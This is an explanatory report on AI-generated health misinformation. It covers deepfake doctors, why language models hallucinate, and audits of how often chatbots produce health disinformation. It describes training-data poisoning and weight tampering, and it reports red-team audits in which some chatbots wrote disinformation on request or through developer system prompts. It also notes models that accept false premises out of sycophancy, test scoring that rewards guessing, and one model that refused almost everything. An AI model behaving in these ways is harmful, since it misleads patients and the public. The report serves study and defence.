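# AI-generated health misinformation on social media, and checking automated health messages before release

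## What is AI-generated health misinformation, and how does it reach people?

AI-generated health misinformation is false or misleading content about health that an artificial intelligence system has written, voiced or drawn, in whole or in part. It circulates as social media posts, videos, adverts, text messages and chatbot answers. Some of it comes from people who want to sell something or deceive, and some from health organisations that use the same kind of software to write to the public and fail to catch a mistake.

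Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a grey-haired man in a white coat says in an online video that he is a cardiologist. He tells viewers that a beetroot capsule clears blocked arteries in three weeks, mentions a university trial, and points to a link below the video. Neither the cardiologist nor the trial exists, and the capsules do nothing for arteries. A seller used one program to write the script and another to generate the face and voice.

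Suppose a county health department uses software to remind residents about a vaccine that it offers from the age of 50. The software writes a post with the right clinic address and phone number, but invites everyone "aged 65 or over" to book. Nobody reads the post before it goes out. Residents between 50 and 64 conclude that the reminder isn't for them, and they have little reason to doubt it because it came from the health department.

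Many sellers use AI-generated videos of apparent experts to promote health products. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes a video in which an apparent public health expert, made with AI, promoted ineffective and potentially harmful supplements to women going through the menopause. *Revealed*, an investigation by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, followed links from deepfakes of academics (fabricated videos that show real people saying things they never said) to a website that sold the kind of remedy the videos praised. *YouTube's fake doctors* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking outlet Maldita.es, counted more than 1,000 channels with fake AI doctors.

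How a false message can be stopped depends on who controls its publication and what they want. The health department wants its posts to be correct and decides when they appear, so it can check what the software writes before the public sees it. The seller also decides when the video appears but has no wish to check it. Platforms and regulators therefore have to check what sellers and propagandists publish, usually after it has appeared. The two routes can also overlap, because an agency's software may draw on web pages that a seller has filled with false claims.

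### Terms

A language model wrote both messages. Language models are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on them. In *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a review of research on the subject, Nan (2026) traces the models' errors to this predictive design, which favours plausible wording over correct facts. Fluent, confident output that is false or made up is called a hallucination.

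Nan distinguishes hallucinations that contradict a document supplied to the model from those that add something that can't be confirmed from the document. Suppose the health department had supplied its current vaccine guidance. If the model wrote 65 instead of 50, it would contradict the guidance, and an editor could find the error by comparing the two texts. If the model added a promise of free parking at the clinic, the editor would have to call the clinic to check.

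Supplying documents in this way is called retrieval. Software gives the model material from a search or a database so that it doesn't answer from memory alone. Nan counts retrieval among the safeguards that have improved newer systems, and warns that findings on earlier models may overstate some failures of current ones. But retrieval also passes on any errors in the database. If the department's files still contain last year's guidance, a model that follows them faithfully will give the old age limit every time.

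Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent. Disinformation is misinformation that someone makes or spreads in order to mislead. The supplement video is disinformation if the seller knows that the capsules are useless. A viewer who believes the video and forwards it spreads misinformation, as does the health department that gave the wrong age for the vaccine. Intent matters when a court or platform decides on a penalty, but it doesn't change the effect on a 55-year-old who skips the vaccine.

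The health department's post is an automated health message, meaning a post, text or advert about health that software writes, selects or tailors for an audience on behalf of an agency or organisation. Like most such messages, it contains several claims. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false and that someone can check on its own. The address, the phone number and the age limit are separate claims. The address and phone number are correct, but the age limit, which determines who turns up, is false.

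### Why health is a difficult subject

Committees revise health guidance, including age limits, doses and schedules, but a language model's training stops on a particular date. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, point out that a model trained before a revision presents the old advice as confidently as it presents settled knowledge. A claim that was true in the training text can therefore be false by the time it is posted, or become false later while the post is still online.

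Whether health advice is right also depends on who is reading it. Potassium-based salt substitutes help many people lower their blood pressure, but they can be dangerous for people with advanced kidney disease, whose bodies clear potassium poorly. A post recommending them to "everyone with high blood pressure" could therefore harm some readers without containing any invented facts. *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which uses Bangla as its case study, relays a warning from health experts who make online content that accurate advice can do as much damage as outright misinformation when it is extended to people it does not fit.

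A message can also mislead by leaving something out. "Half the people who took this supplement slept better" may be true, but it is misleading if half the people on a dummy pill in the same trial slept better too. *RCMN* (2026), a dataset and benchmark for misleading public messages, compares the conclusion that a message encourages with the conclusion that the evidence supports. In messages that were not misleading, the two were generally close. This test is more useful for health messages than checking only whether each sentence is true, but it is harder to automate. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), an experiment with news previews, found that standard models that read text and images together often missed misleading omissions. Models that reasoned in steps caught more of them but also raised more false alarms on harmless previews.

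Malkoç (2026) argues in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* that people view political and commercial messages with some suspicion but are often more receptive to messages that show signs of medical authority. Language models can easily produce such signs, including clinical vocabulary and journal references. Malkoç offers this argument as a framework for others to test, and notes that deference to doctors varies widely between people and cultures.

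### What generation changes

False cures are much older than computers, but the human work involved used to limit them. Somebody had to write the pamphlet, sound like a doctor, translate the text and find a presenter. Language models and video generators remove most of that work. Malkoç puts the marginal cost of health misinformation, the cost of producing one more piece, at close to zero. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Deceitful AI Videos Mislead Seniors on Important Health Issues* describes YouTube videos for older adults in which AI supplied the script, the pictures, the narration and the studies cited as evidence.

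When cost is no longer a barrier, people can publish more misinformation, and in more languages. The YouTube channels that Maldita.es found spread their advice in more than thirty languages. DeVerna and colleagues cite a comparison by Jin and colleagues (2024) in which models answered health questions less accurately and less consistently in other languages than in English. The models have improved since, but an agency that translates by machine should still test each language separately, because a correct English post is only weak evidence that the Vietnamese version is correct.

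The other change is that a model can tailor a claim, writing versions for young mothers, retired men and people with diabetes, and adjusting each to the habits of a platform. Previously, any different versions of a rumour came from the people who spread it. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) tested tailored writing in ten languages of Central Europe. Tailoring a text to a platform significantly affected how detectable it was as machine-written in all ten, while tailoring it to a group of readers had less effect. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a narrative review, cautions that showing a model can produce such material is different from showing how it affects the people who see it. This caution applies to much of the literature.

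Commercial operators are the obvious users of AI-generated health misinformation. DeVerna and colleagues add state-sponsored actors with an interest in weakening another country's health, for instance by persuading people to refuse vaccination in a pandemic. They also describe groups of automated accounts that repeat the same claim while appearing to be independent. A reader who sees the claim in five posts may treat the repetition as confirmation, even though all five came from one operator.

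Health agencies can benefit from the same technology. They can use it to explain a vaccine in plain words, in a dozen languages, to groups that a general leaflet never reached. The World Health Organization used AI chatbots for guidance during the COVID-19 pandemic. But DeVerna and colleagues argue that while an agency could read a handful of advisories before publishing them, it has no practical way to read millions of versions written for different audiences and languages.

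Software can write more health messages than a department's staff can review. If it writes a version of one advisory for every combination of eight languages, five age groups, six medical conditions and four platforms, it produces 960 texts. At two minutes each, a reviewer needs 32 hours to read them, which a department could manage for an occasional campaign. If the software writes a separate message for each of a million residents, the same reviewer needs more than sixteen years of full-time work.

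Reading a sample of messages helps catch only some errors. If the software took the wrong age from an outdated file, the mistake will probably appear in every message, and the first reader will see it. But if the software makes random errors in one message in a thousand, a reviewer who reads a hundred out of a million messages has about a one in ten chance of finding one, and about a thousand residents will receive a message with an error.

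### How many people get health information this way

In May 2026 the health policy research organisation KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 adults in the United States. It found that 60% used social media for health information or advice at least occasionally, 31% at least once a month, and 16% every day. The share who used AI tools or chatbots for this purpose at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29%.

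Other surveys asked about AI differently and found that about a third of adults use it for health. A KFF (2026) poll from February and March found that 32% had used AI for advice on their physical or mental health in the past year, compared with 80% who had turned to doctors or other health professionals and 68% who had used search engines. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey from June, found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons.

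These figures describe self-reported habits and don't measure how much of what people saw was false, or how much of the social media content was AI-generated. They probably understate contact with AI, because search engines now place AI summaries above their results, and people read those without having chosen a chatbot. People can also come across AI content on social media without looking for it. DeVerna and colleagues separate active seeking, where someone puts a question to a chatbot or search engine, from incidental exposure, where a health claim turns up in a feed. Unlike someone who asks a chatbot, a person scrolling past a post may never find out that a machine wrote it.

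Some groups use social media for health information more than others. KFF found that 40% of adults under 30 did so monthly, as did 40% of people with incomes below $40,000. Among uninsured adults who used social media for this purpose, 32% said a major reason was the lack of a regular provider or the cost of seeing one. A doctor is less likely to correct what these people have read.

Most users also don't look for a correction. Of those who used social media for health information, 36% followed up with a doctor or other professional every time or most of the time, and 21% checked a health agency's website that often. Even if the county health department's website gives the correct age limit, most people who saw the wrong one in their feed will not check there.

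### What a check before release must establish

A pre-release check is any test of a message's accuracy done before the public can see it. For an automated health message, the check has to establish that each claim is true, that each cited source is real and supports the claim, and that the message suits its audience.

A health message can seem accurate overall and still contain a wrong number, so the checker has to compare every claim with the guidance in force on the day of release. The checker also has to consider what a reader would conclude from the whole message, since true claims can still mislead if the message leaves something out.

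The sources cited in a health message need a separate check. A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist, while an unsupported citation leads to a real work that does not say what the message claims. Searching a library catalogue can expose a fabricated reference, but a person or program has to read the work to find an unsupported citation. Even a real source that supports the claim may be worthless. KFF recounts an experiment in which researchers invented a skin condition, "bixonimania", and uploaded fake papers about it to a server for unreviewed research. Several major chatbots later described the condition as real, and a peer-reviewed article, since retracted, cited the papers. A message about bixonimania could have passed a citation check because the papers it cited existed and supported its claims.

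Whether a health message suits its reader depends on facts that are not in the text. A reminder about a live vaccine, which contains a weakened form of the germ, may be accurate and well sourced but wrong for a patient whose immune system has been weakened by chemotherapy. The checker needs to know who is on the mailing list to catch this. A social media post written for one group can reach anybody, so the post itself has to include the age limits and exceptions.

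## How do language models come to produce false health claims?

A language model may write a false health claim by mistake or because the user asked for one. The mistakes have several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another. For instance, an up-to-date database helps when a vaccine schedule has changed, but it doesn't stop the model from leaving out exceptions when it shortens the text.

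### Predicting likely text

A language model learns regular patterns well during pretraining, the stage where it learns to predict text. Spelling, grammar and the tone of a medical leaflet recur in millions of documents, so the model rarely gets them wrong. But the maximum dose of a rarely prescribed drug may appear in only one document, and the model can't work it out from other doses. When a user asks for that dose, the model still gives a number and a unit because that is what usually comes next in such a sentence, and the number may be wrong.

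Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that pretraining leads to such errors even if the training text contains none. Their argument compares writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random falsehoods. The model acts as judge, and a statement counts as "true" if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The error rates in writing and in judging are then related as follows:

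error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. For a dose, there might be one right answer and fifty wrong ones, so V/E would be 0.02. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model misjudges 15% of statements about doses and δ is 0.01, it will write a wrong dose at least 27% of the time.

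For facts that follow no pattern, the proof gives a simpler rule. The error rate of a model that has only been pretrained should be at least the share of those facts that appeared exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times. By the same reasoning, a model should be more reliable on the usual dose of paracetamol than on the dose of a drug for a rare disease. The rule fits doses only loosely, because similar drugs often have similar doses, which makes doses less arbitrary than birthdays.

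Telling a model to answer only when sure may not help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of their paper, that they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Rewards for guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors, and a model can learn to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, most of whom did the work at OpenAI, argue that the usual tests of models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of naming the right dose, a guess scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores none. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average.

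On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declined many questions and made far fewer errors. But o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, so a developer who chose between them by that score would choose the less trustworthy model.

The researchers then tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and withheld its response if the two answers disagreed. The models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so the safeguard would make them look worse on most leaderboards.

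They propose writing the scoring rule into the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 99% for a penalty of 99, which might suit a question about a child's dose. When the rule was stated, GPT-5-mini scored higher than o4-mini.

Training on human ratings can also encourage false health claims. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and that training then pushes the model towards what they like. When someone asks whether cranberry juice prevents bladder infections, such ratings would favour a firm yes over an honest account of mixed evidence.

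Researchers reach different but compatible conclusions about whether hallucination can be eliminated, because they define it differently. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which is concerned with confident falsehoods, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. OpenAI's definition is more useful to a health agency, because an editor can fill in a dose that the software left blank but may not notice one that it invented.

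### Errors in the training text

Declining to answer helps only when the model is uncertain, and a model can be confidently wrong. Many people believe that someone with a nosebleed should tilt their head back, although first-aid guidance is to lean forward. A model trained on thousands of examples of the wrong advice may give it every time. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models can repeat a widely memorised misconception consistently and with confidence. Asking the same model several times, as Kalai and colleagues' safeguard does, won't expose that kind of error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) similarly notes that a wrong answer need not be a random guess, citing TruthfulQA, a test on which models reproduce familiar human misconceptions.

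Models also elaborate on the false claims they have learned. Nan reports that they often give a long rationale that includes causes, scientific-sounding language and a moral. A user who asks why a detox tea cleans the liver may get a paragraph about enzymes and toxins that is more persuasive than the tea's advert.

Outdated advice can cause errors even in a model trained after the advice changed. If a vaccine's starting age was 65 for ten years before a committee lowered it to 50, most pages about the vaccine still give 65, and the model will favour the number that appears most often in its training data.

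There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. *Artificial intelligence in medical and biological research* cites studies of ChatGPT in clinical scenarios that frequently found outdated or oversimplified content, some of it at odds with current guidelines. Because outdated and oversimplified content are grouped together, it is unclear how much of the problem comes from old data. In 2023, *ChatGPT- versus human-generated answers to frequently asked questions about diabetes* reported a related concern that developers could not train models on much of the medical literature because it is behind paywalls. A model may therefore learn about a new finding mainly from news reports and blogs.

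Someone can also plant false claims in the training text, which researchers call data poisoning. An opponent of vaccination might publish thousands of pages linking a vaccine to infertility and wait for developers to collect them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful responses to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%. The model's scores on standard language tests did not change, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have detected the poisoning.

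In a training set of a trillion words, one part in 100,000 is ten million words, or about a hundred long books. But language models can write that much cheaply. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, attributes the danger to developers' dependence on unverified text from the internet. A seller who publishes large numbers of web pages about supplements could have a similar effect without meaning to influence any model.

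Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compared the model's output with a structured database of medical knowledge. It caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Such a filter checks the finished text, so it can catch false claims whether they came from poisoning or from ordinary error.

Someone can also tamper with a model after training. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planted false medical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A health agency that downloads a model from an unofficial source therefore can't assume it is the version the developer released.

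### Errors from documents and from shortening

Retrieval gives the model current guidance only if the search finds it. A county's files may hold both the 2023 and 2026 versions of a leaflet on food allergies in babies. Search software often ranks passages by how closely they match the question, and the older passage may match better. The open web is riskier because a page that sells a remedy can closely match a question about it, and even an invented disease, such as bixonimania, can have papers written about it.

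Models are good at copying facts from a document. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 50 discharge summaries from ten Chinese hospitals. Hospital doctors write these summaries when a patient leaves. All seven models extracted details such as the reason for admission with more than 90% accuracy, but the extracted details are only correct if the document is.

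The same models were less accurate at summarising than at extracting information. The best of them, a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Microsoft's Copilot, answered 97.7% of the extraction questions correctly but 87.5% of the summarisation questions. GPT-4o in ChatGPT scored 92.3% on extraction and 71% on summarisation. The summaries covered symptoms, the course of the disease, follow-up needs and medication, so these figures are only indirect evidence about social media posts.

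When a language model shortens health information to fit a social media post, it can leave out important qualifications. For example, a model might shorten "Daily low-dose aspirin lowers the risk of another heart attack in people who have already had one, but it can cause serious bleeding" to "Daily aspirin lowers the risk of heart attack." Every word of the post comes from the original, but the post encourages healthy people to take a drug whose risk of bleeding may outweigh the benefit for them.

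### Accepting a false premise

Users often ask questions that contain a mistake. Someone who asks how much vitamin C to take to cure the flu assumes that vitamin C cures it, and a model that replies with a dose reinforces that mistake. Training encourages such replies. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so models trained on their ratings learn to agree.

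*When Helpfulness Backfires*, a 2025 study of medical requests, attributes models' false health claims to an overemphasis on helpfulness, which can lead a model to comply with illogical requests. Its preprint describes tests based on 550 common drugs, each with a brand name and a generic name, so a request could treat the two names as different medicines. The models did not reliably resist illogical requests, even when they had the knowledge to identify the flaw. A high score on a medical exam is therefore weak evidence that a model will correct a user who is wrong.

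In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and colleagues tested how often models accept false claims in the text they receive. As *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes, the researchers gave 20 models three kinds of text. For the first, two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. The second was social media text, made up of 140 examples of health misinformation that physicians picked from more than 760 forum posts. The third was 300 invented clinical cases, which physicians also checked.

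The study used a neutral prompt to ask the model whether the text contained anything medically incorrect. Ten further prompts presented the same claim with a faulty argument, such as an appeal to its popularity. HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports 158,000 neutral prompts. Including ten reworded versions of each, and counting questions about both the misinformation and the faulty reasoning every time, brings the total to about 3.5 million, which fits the reported figure of more than 3.4 million. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

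The models accepted the false claim in 31.7% of the neutral prompts (50,108). The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for social media text. One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Such bleeding can be an emergency, but several models treated the advice as ordinary guidance.

Most of the faulty arguments made the models less likely to accept the claim or had no significant effect. When the prompt presented the claim as popular, acceptance fell to 11.9%. But acceptance rose to 35% when a senior clinician appeared to endorse the claim, and to 34% when the prompt warned of serious consequences for ignoring it, according to Science-Based Medicine, a website that examines medical claims. The difference probably arises because phrases like "everyone says this works" often accompany bad advice in the training text,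 while a doctor's endorsement usually accompanies good advice.

The differences between models were larger than the effects of most framings. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion typically stayed below 25%. Extra training on medical text did not guarantee better results. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none of the false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

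Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct (Reuters, *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, 2026). The gap between discharge notes and forum posts is weaker support for this than it looks, because the two sets contained different falsehoods. Forum myths, such as treating an ailment with rectal garlic, are often well known, while the false recommendations in the notes were new and sounded reasonable, so they may have been harder to spot. The ten framings are a fairer test of wording because the claim stayed the same, and in that test a doctor's endorsement added only about three percentage points.

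The overall figure of 31.7% depends on the mix of texts that the researchers chose. It is the share of errors that models missed when asked to look for them, and a model that is only summarising a note might pass on more. But newer systems may miss fewer, because GPT-4o and Llama 3 were already old when the study appeared, and larger models generally did better. The test also required a yes or no answer, so models could not express doubt.

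### False claims on request

A language model can produce false health claims by following a user's request for disinformation. Providers try to prevent this by training models to decline such requests, and they may add filters that screen users' prompts and the model's output.

Early tests showed how much disinformation a model without effective safeguards could produce. In 2023, Menz and colleagues used one publicly available model to write 102 blog posts containing more than 17,000 words of disinformation about vaccines and vaping. According to *Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for Artificial Intelligence Vigilance* (2024), the writing took 65 minutes, and other AI tools made 20 realistic pictures to go with the posts in under two minutes. The researchers had no special skill in getting round safeguards.

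In a larger audit that followed in September 2023, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (*Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, 2024) sent five chatbots 40 direct requests each for posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. ChatGPT wrote all 40, Google's Bard wrote 37, and Meta's Llama 2 wrote 36. Claude 2 and Microsoft's Copilot wrote none and also refused 80 indirect requests each.

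Copilot and ChatGPT both ran on GPT-4, so the difference between them must have come from what each company had built around the model. When the researchers repeated the test 12 weeks later, Copilot now produced disinformation, while Claude still refused. The researchers reported the failures to the developers but received no response.

In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) studied a different user, a developer who builds a chatbot on top of someone else's model. They tested whether such a developer could make the chatbot give the public false answers in a convincing scientific tone. Each of five models answered ten health questions twice. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20 answers. Overall, 88 of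 the 100 answers were disinformation, including claims that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. People using such a chatbot would not have asked for false answers and might have no sign that they were getting them.

The most recent of these audits, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026), again tested consumer chatbots. Between 27 and 30 November 2025, the researchers sent 90 English requests to each of six platforms, a third of them direct and the rest indirect. The requests covered six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that sugar causes cancer. Two reviewers classed an answer as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.

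| Platform and model | Disinformation after 30 direct requests | Disinformation after 60 indirect requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 46 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 35 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 52 |

Gemini complied with nearly every indirect request, but an audit with direct requests alone would have ranked it level with ChatGPT and Claude. Since the first round of the 2023 audit, ChatGPT had gone from writing everything the researchers asked for to writing nothing, while Copilot had gone from refusing every direct request to fulfilling almost half. The two chatbots ran on closely related OpenAI models, so the company that runs a chatbot can matter as much as the company that trained the model.

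DeepSeek, which was not in that audit, did badly in a separate comparison. Yang and colleagues tested two DeepSeek models and five versions of OpenAI's models between 27 February and 12 March 2025. They asked each model for disinformation 50 times, on topics from 14 medical specialties, and made up to three further attempts if it declined. DeepSeek-V3 complied all 50 times and DeepSeek-R1 49 times. The reasoning version of GPT-4o in Copilot complied least often, 35 times. Across all seven models, 36% of the requests succeeded at the first attempt, half succeeded later and 14% never did. More than half of the references the models supplied on request did not exist.

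These rates probably overstate the danger somewhat. Some of the topics had no clear right answer, such as whether coffee is bad for the heart, and arguing one side of an open question is not necessarily disinformation. Allowing up to four attempts also produces higher totals than sending each request once. The comparison between DeepSeek and the OpenAI models is more reliable, since all seven were tested on the same topics with the same procedure.

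### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate applies only to the requests, product and dates tested. A chatbot that refuses 90 requests out of 90 could still fail on about 3% of similar requests. The 2026 audit covered English text on six well-known myths, so it is weak evidence of how chatbots handle a new rumour, a request in another language or a request for a picture. Developers have also replaced several of the tested models since November 2025. Copilot's behaviour changed within 12 weeks in 2023, so the newer versions may not behave as the old ones did.

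The measured rate of disinformation also depends on how a study counts it. Modi and colleagues did not count an answer as disinformation if it carried a clear disclaimer. That is reasonable for a chatbot's own users, who will see the disclaimer, but a seller can delete it before posting the rest of the answer.

A chatbot that refuses to write disinformation can still make errors. ChatGPT and Claude turned down every request in the 2026 audit, but those requests were for well-known falsehoods. A health department that asks for an ordinary vaccine reminder may still get one with the wrong age, because the safeguard responds to the user's apparent purpose and the department's purpose is harmless. A safeguard can also be too strict. A chatbot that rejected every request containing a myth would score perfectly in such an audit, but it could not help the department write a post explaining why vaccines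 do not cause autism.

The largest gap is open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. More than 820 hospitals in China had deployed DeepSeek by May 2025, and Yang and colleagues explain that it appeals to hospitals because patient records can stay in the building. But a seller who runs a downloaded model also avoids the provider's filters, and the provider can't see the requests or cut off access. The seller can also retrain the model, which may remove any tendency to refuse. A company can improve the safeguards in its next release, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. Refusals by ChatGPT and Claude therefore make little difference to a seller whose downloaded model writes well enough to sell capsules.

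## How much AI-generated health misinformation is on social media, and who posts it?

Nobody has measured what share of health posts on social media is both AI-generated and false. Journalists, fact-checkers and a marketing agency have counted AI videos in search results, accounts that feature invented doctors, and adverts that quote such doctors. None of these counts comes from a peer-reviewed study, and most cover material the investigators went looking for. The counts are better evidence of who makes such posts and how the posts earn money than of how common the posts are.

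### TikTok search results

The most widely quoted percentages come from Hallam, a British digital marketing agency, which published an analysis of 1,198 TikTok videos in July 2026. Its researchers opened a new account to reduce the influence of past viewing, then collected the top videos for 25 search terms about health, money, education, careers and public information. They checked each video for signs of AI, such as synthetic voices, distorted images and repetitive scripts, and found them in 235, about one in five.

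Health had the highest share of AI content, at 40%, but that figure rests on only about 250 videos. Hallam examined roughly 50 results for each of five health-related search terms. AI content made up 84% of the results for "health tips", 44% for "fitness", 28% for "doctor advice", 24% for "nutrition tips" and 18% for "mental health tips". Without "health tips", the average would be 28.5%.

TikTok rejected the findings, saying they came "from a marketing agency with commercial interests" and did not accurately reflect the platform, according to The Next Web's *AI-generated 'doctors' peddling fake cures on TikTok are a 'huge danger'*. Hallam does have an interest in the subject, and its report advises brands on using AI in their marketing. But it published its method and many of its search terms, so other researchers can repeat much of the work. TikTok could give a better estimate from its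 own data, but the reply The Next Web quotes contains no alternative figure.

A bigger problem is that Hallam did not check whether the advice in the videos was correct. It also counted AI-assisted videos, and treated AI-generated music as one sign of AI use. The 40% could therefore include a video of a dietitian giving correct advice over AI-generated music.

UChicago Medicine's *Health information on TikTok* describes an older study in which nearly 60% of videos from influencers without medical training contained non-factual information, compared with 15% of videos from medical professionals. As a rough estimate, if Hallam's AI videos were wrong as often as the influencers' videos, about 24% of the top health results would be AI-generated and contain something false, or 6% if they were wrong as often as the professionals' videos.

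Those influencers also show that people produce plenty of health misinformation without AI. A study by the sociologist Stephanie Alice Baker found that as many as 81% of the cancer cures creators promoted on TikTok were fake, according to Lacroix, writing for City St George's, University of London. An AI video that replaces a human one in search results may be no less accurate.

Search results also differ from what people see when they scroll, because TikTok chooses most of the videos in a user's feed. Someone with a particular worry will also usually search for something more specific than "health tips". The Next Web mentions a separate study in which nearly 60% of the videos shown to new TikTok users were "AI slop", meaning low-quality content mass-produced with AI, but that figure is not specific to health.

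### Accounts on other platforms

Maldita.es has compiled the longest lists of accounts. In July 2026 it published a count of YouTube channels with fake AI doctors, as well as *From WellnessMaddie to Seu Augusto and Monk Chen* (2026), which covers Instagram. Its *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) followed in September and lists Facebook profiles and pages in English and Spanish. Two shorter lists had appeared earlier in the year, one from Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online, and the other in *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) by Science Feedback, a non-profit that checks scientific claims.

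| Investigation | Platform | Accounts found | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, January | Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok and YouTube | More than 24 | 8.5 million followers |
| Science Feedback, February | TikTok | 18 | Several hundred thousand followers for most accounts |
| Maldita.es, July | Instagram | 250 | 53.7 million followers |
| Maldita.es, July | YouTube | 1,046 | 23.7 million subscribers |
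| Maldita.es, September | Facebook | 232 | 81.5 million followers |

These numbers are minimums, and Maldita.es says it came across more accounts than it listed. For the Instagram list, Maldita.es started with profiles that had turned up in its feed and then searched the accounts connected with them. Science Feedback searched TikTok for "doctor advice", followed the platform's suggestions for similar accounts, and found its 18 accounts in a few hours. Both methods are good for finding related accounts, but they can't establish what share of all health accounts these make up.

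Follower totals are a poor measure of how many people saw the posts. One person can follow several of these accounts, so adding up the last column would count some people many times. Many followers never see a given post, while recommendations show some posts to many people who don't follow the account. The YouTube channels had about 1.84 billion views, or roughly 78 for every subscriber. Their approximately 96,400 videos averaged about 19,000 views each, although a few had far more.

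Most of the accounts looked new. More than 77% of the YouTube channels had opened since January 2025, and 76.8% of the Instagram accounts had opened in the first half of 2026. This is consistent with a rapid increase, but platforms also remove accounts, so older ones are less likely to still be online and counted. An account can also be much older than its AI-generated content. One YouTube channel with an AI doctor opened in 2006, long before the technology to generate her existed.

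Maldita.es's Facebook investigation is more informative than a count of AI content because Maldita.es checked some of the health claims. All 29 of the Spanish-language accounts with apparent doctors had published misinformation about illnesses, and 41% had published misinformation about cancer. The false claims included that coffee stops cancer and that COVID-19 vaccines cause "turbo cancers", which are not a recognised medical condition. An account needed only one false post to be counted, so these percentages don't measure how many of each account's posts were false.

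The false claims also differ greatly in how dangerous they are. On Instagram, a monk with 1.2 million followers recommended putting cabbage in socks to relieve pain, which is unlikely to hurt anyone. In a video with 3.1 million views, "Felipe", whose profile mentions cardiology, said that three weeks of a cinnamon and vinegar drink would save viewers from paying for insulin or metformin, a common diabetes drug. A person with diabetes who stopped taking insulin could die.

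Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* assessed 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items on all subjects, from January 2025 to March 2026, for both falsehood and potential harm. It judged 94 of them substantively false or misleading, but only 46 to have a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms. Full Fact calls the collection a snapshot, so these proportions may not hold for health posts or for AI content in general.

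### How the business works

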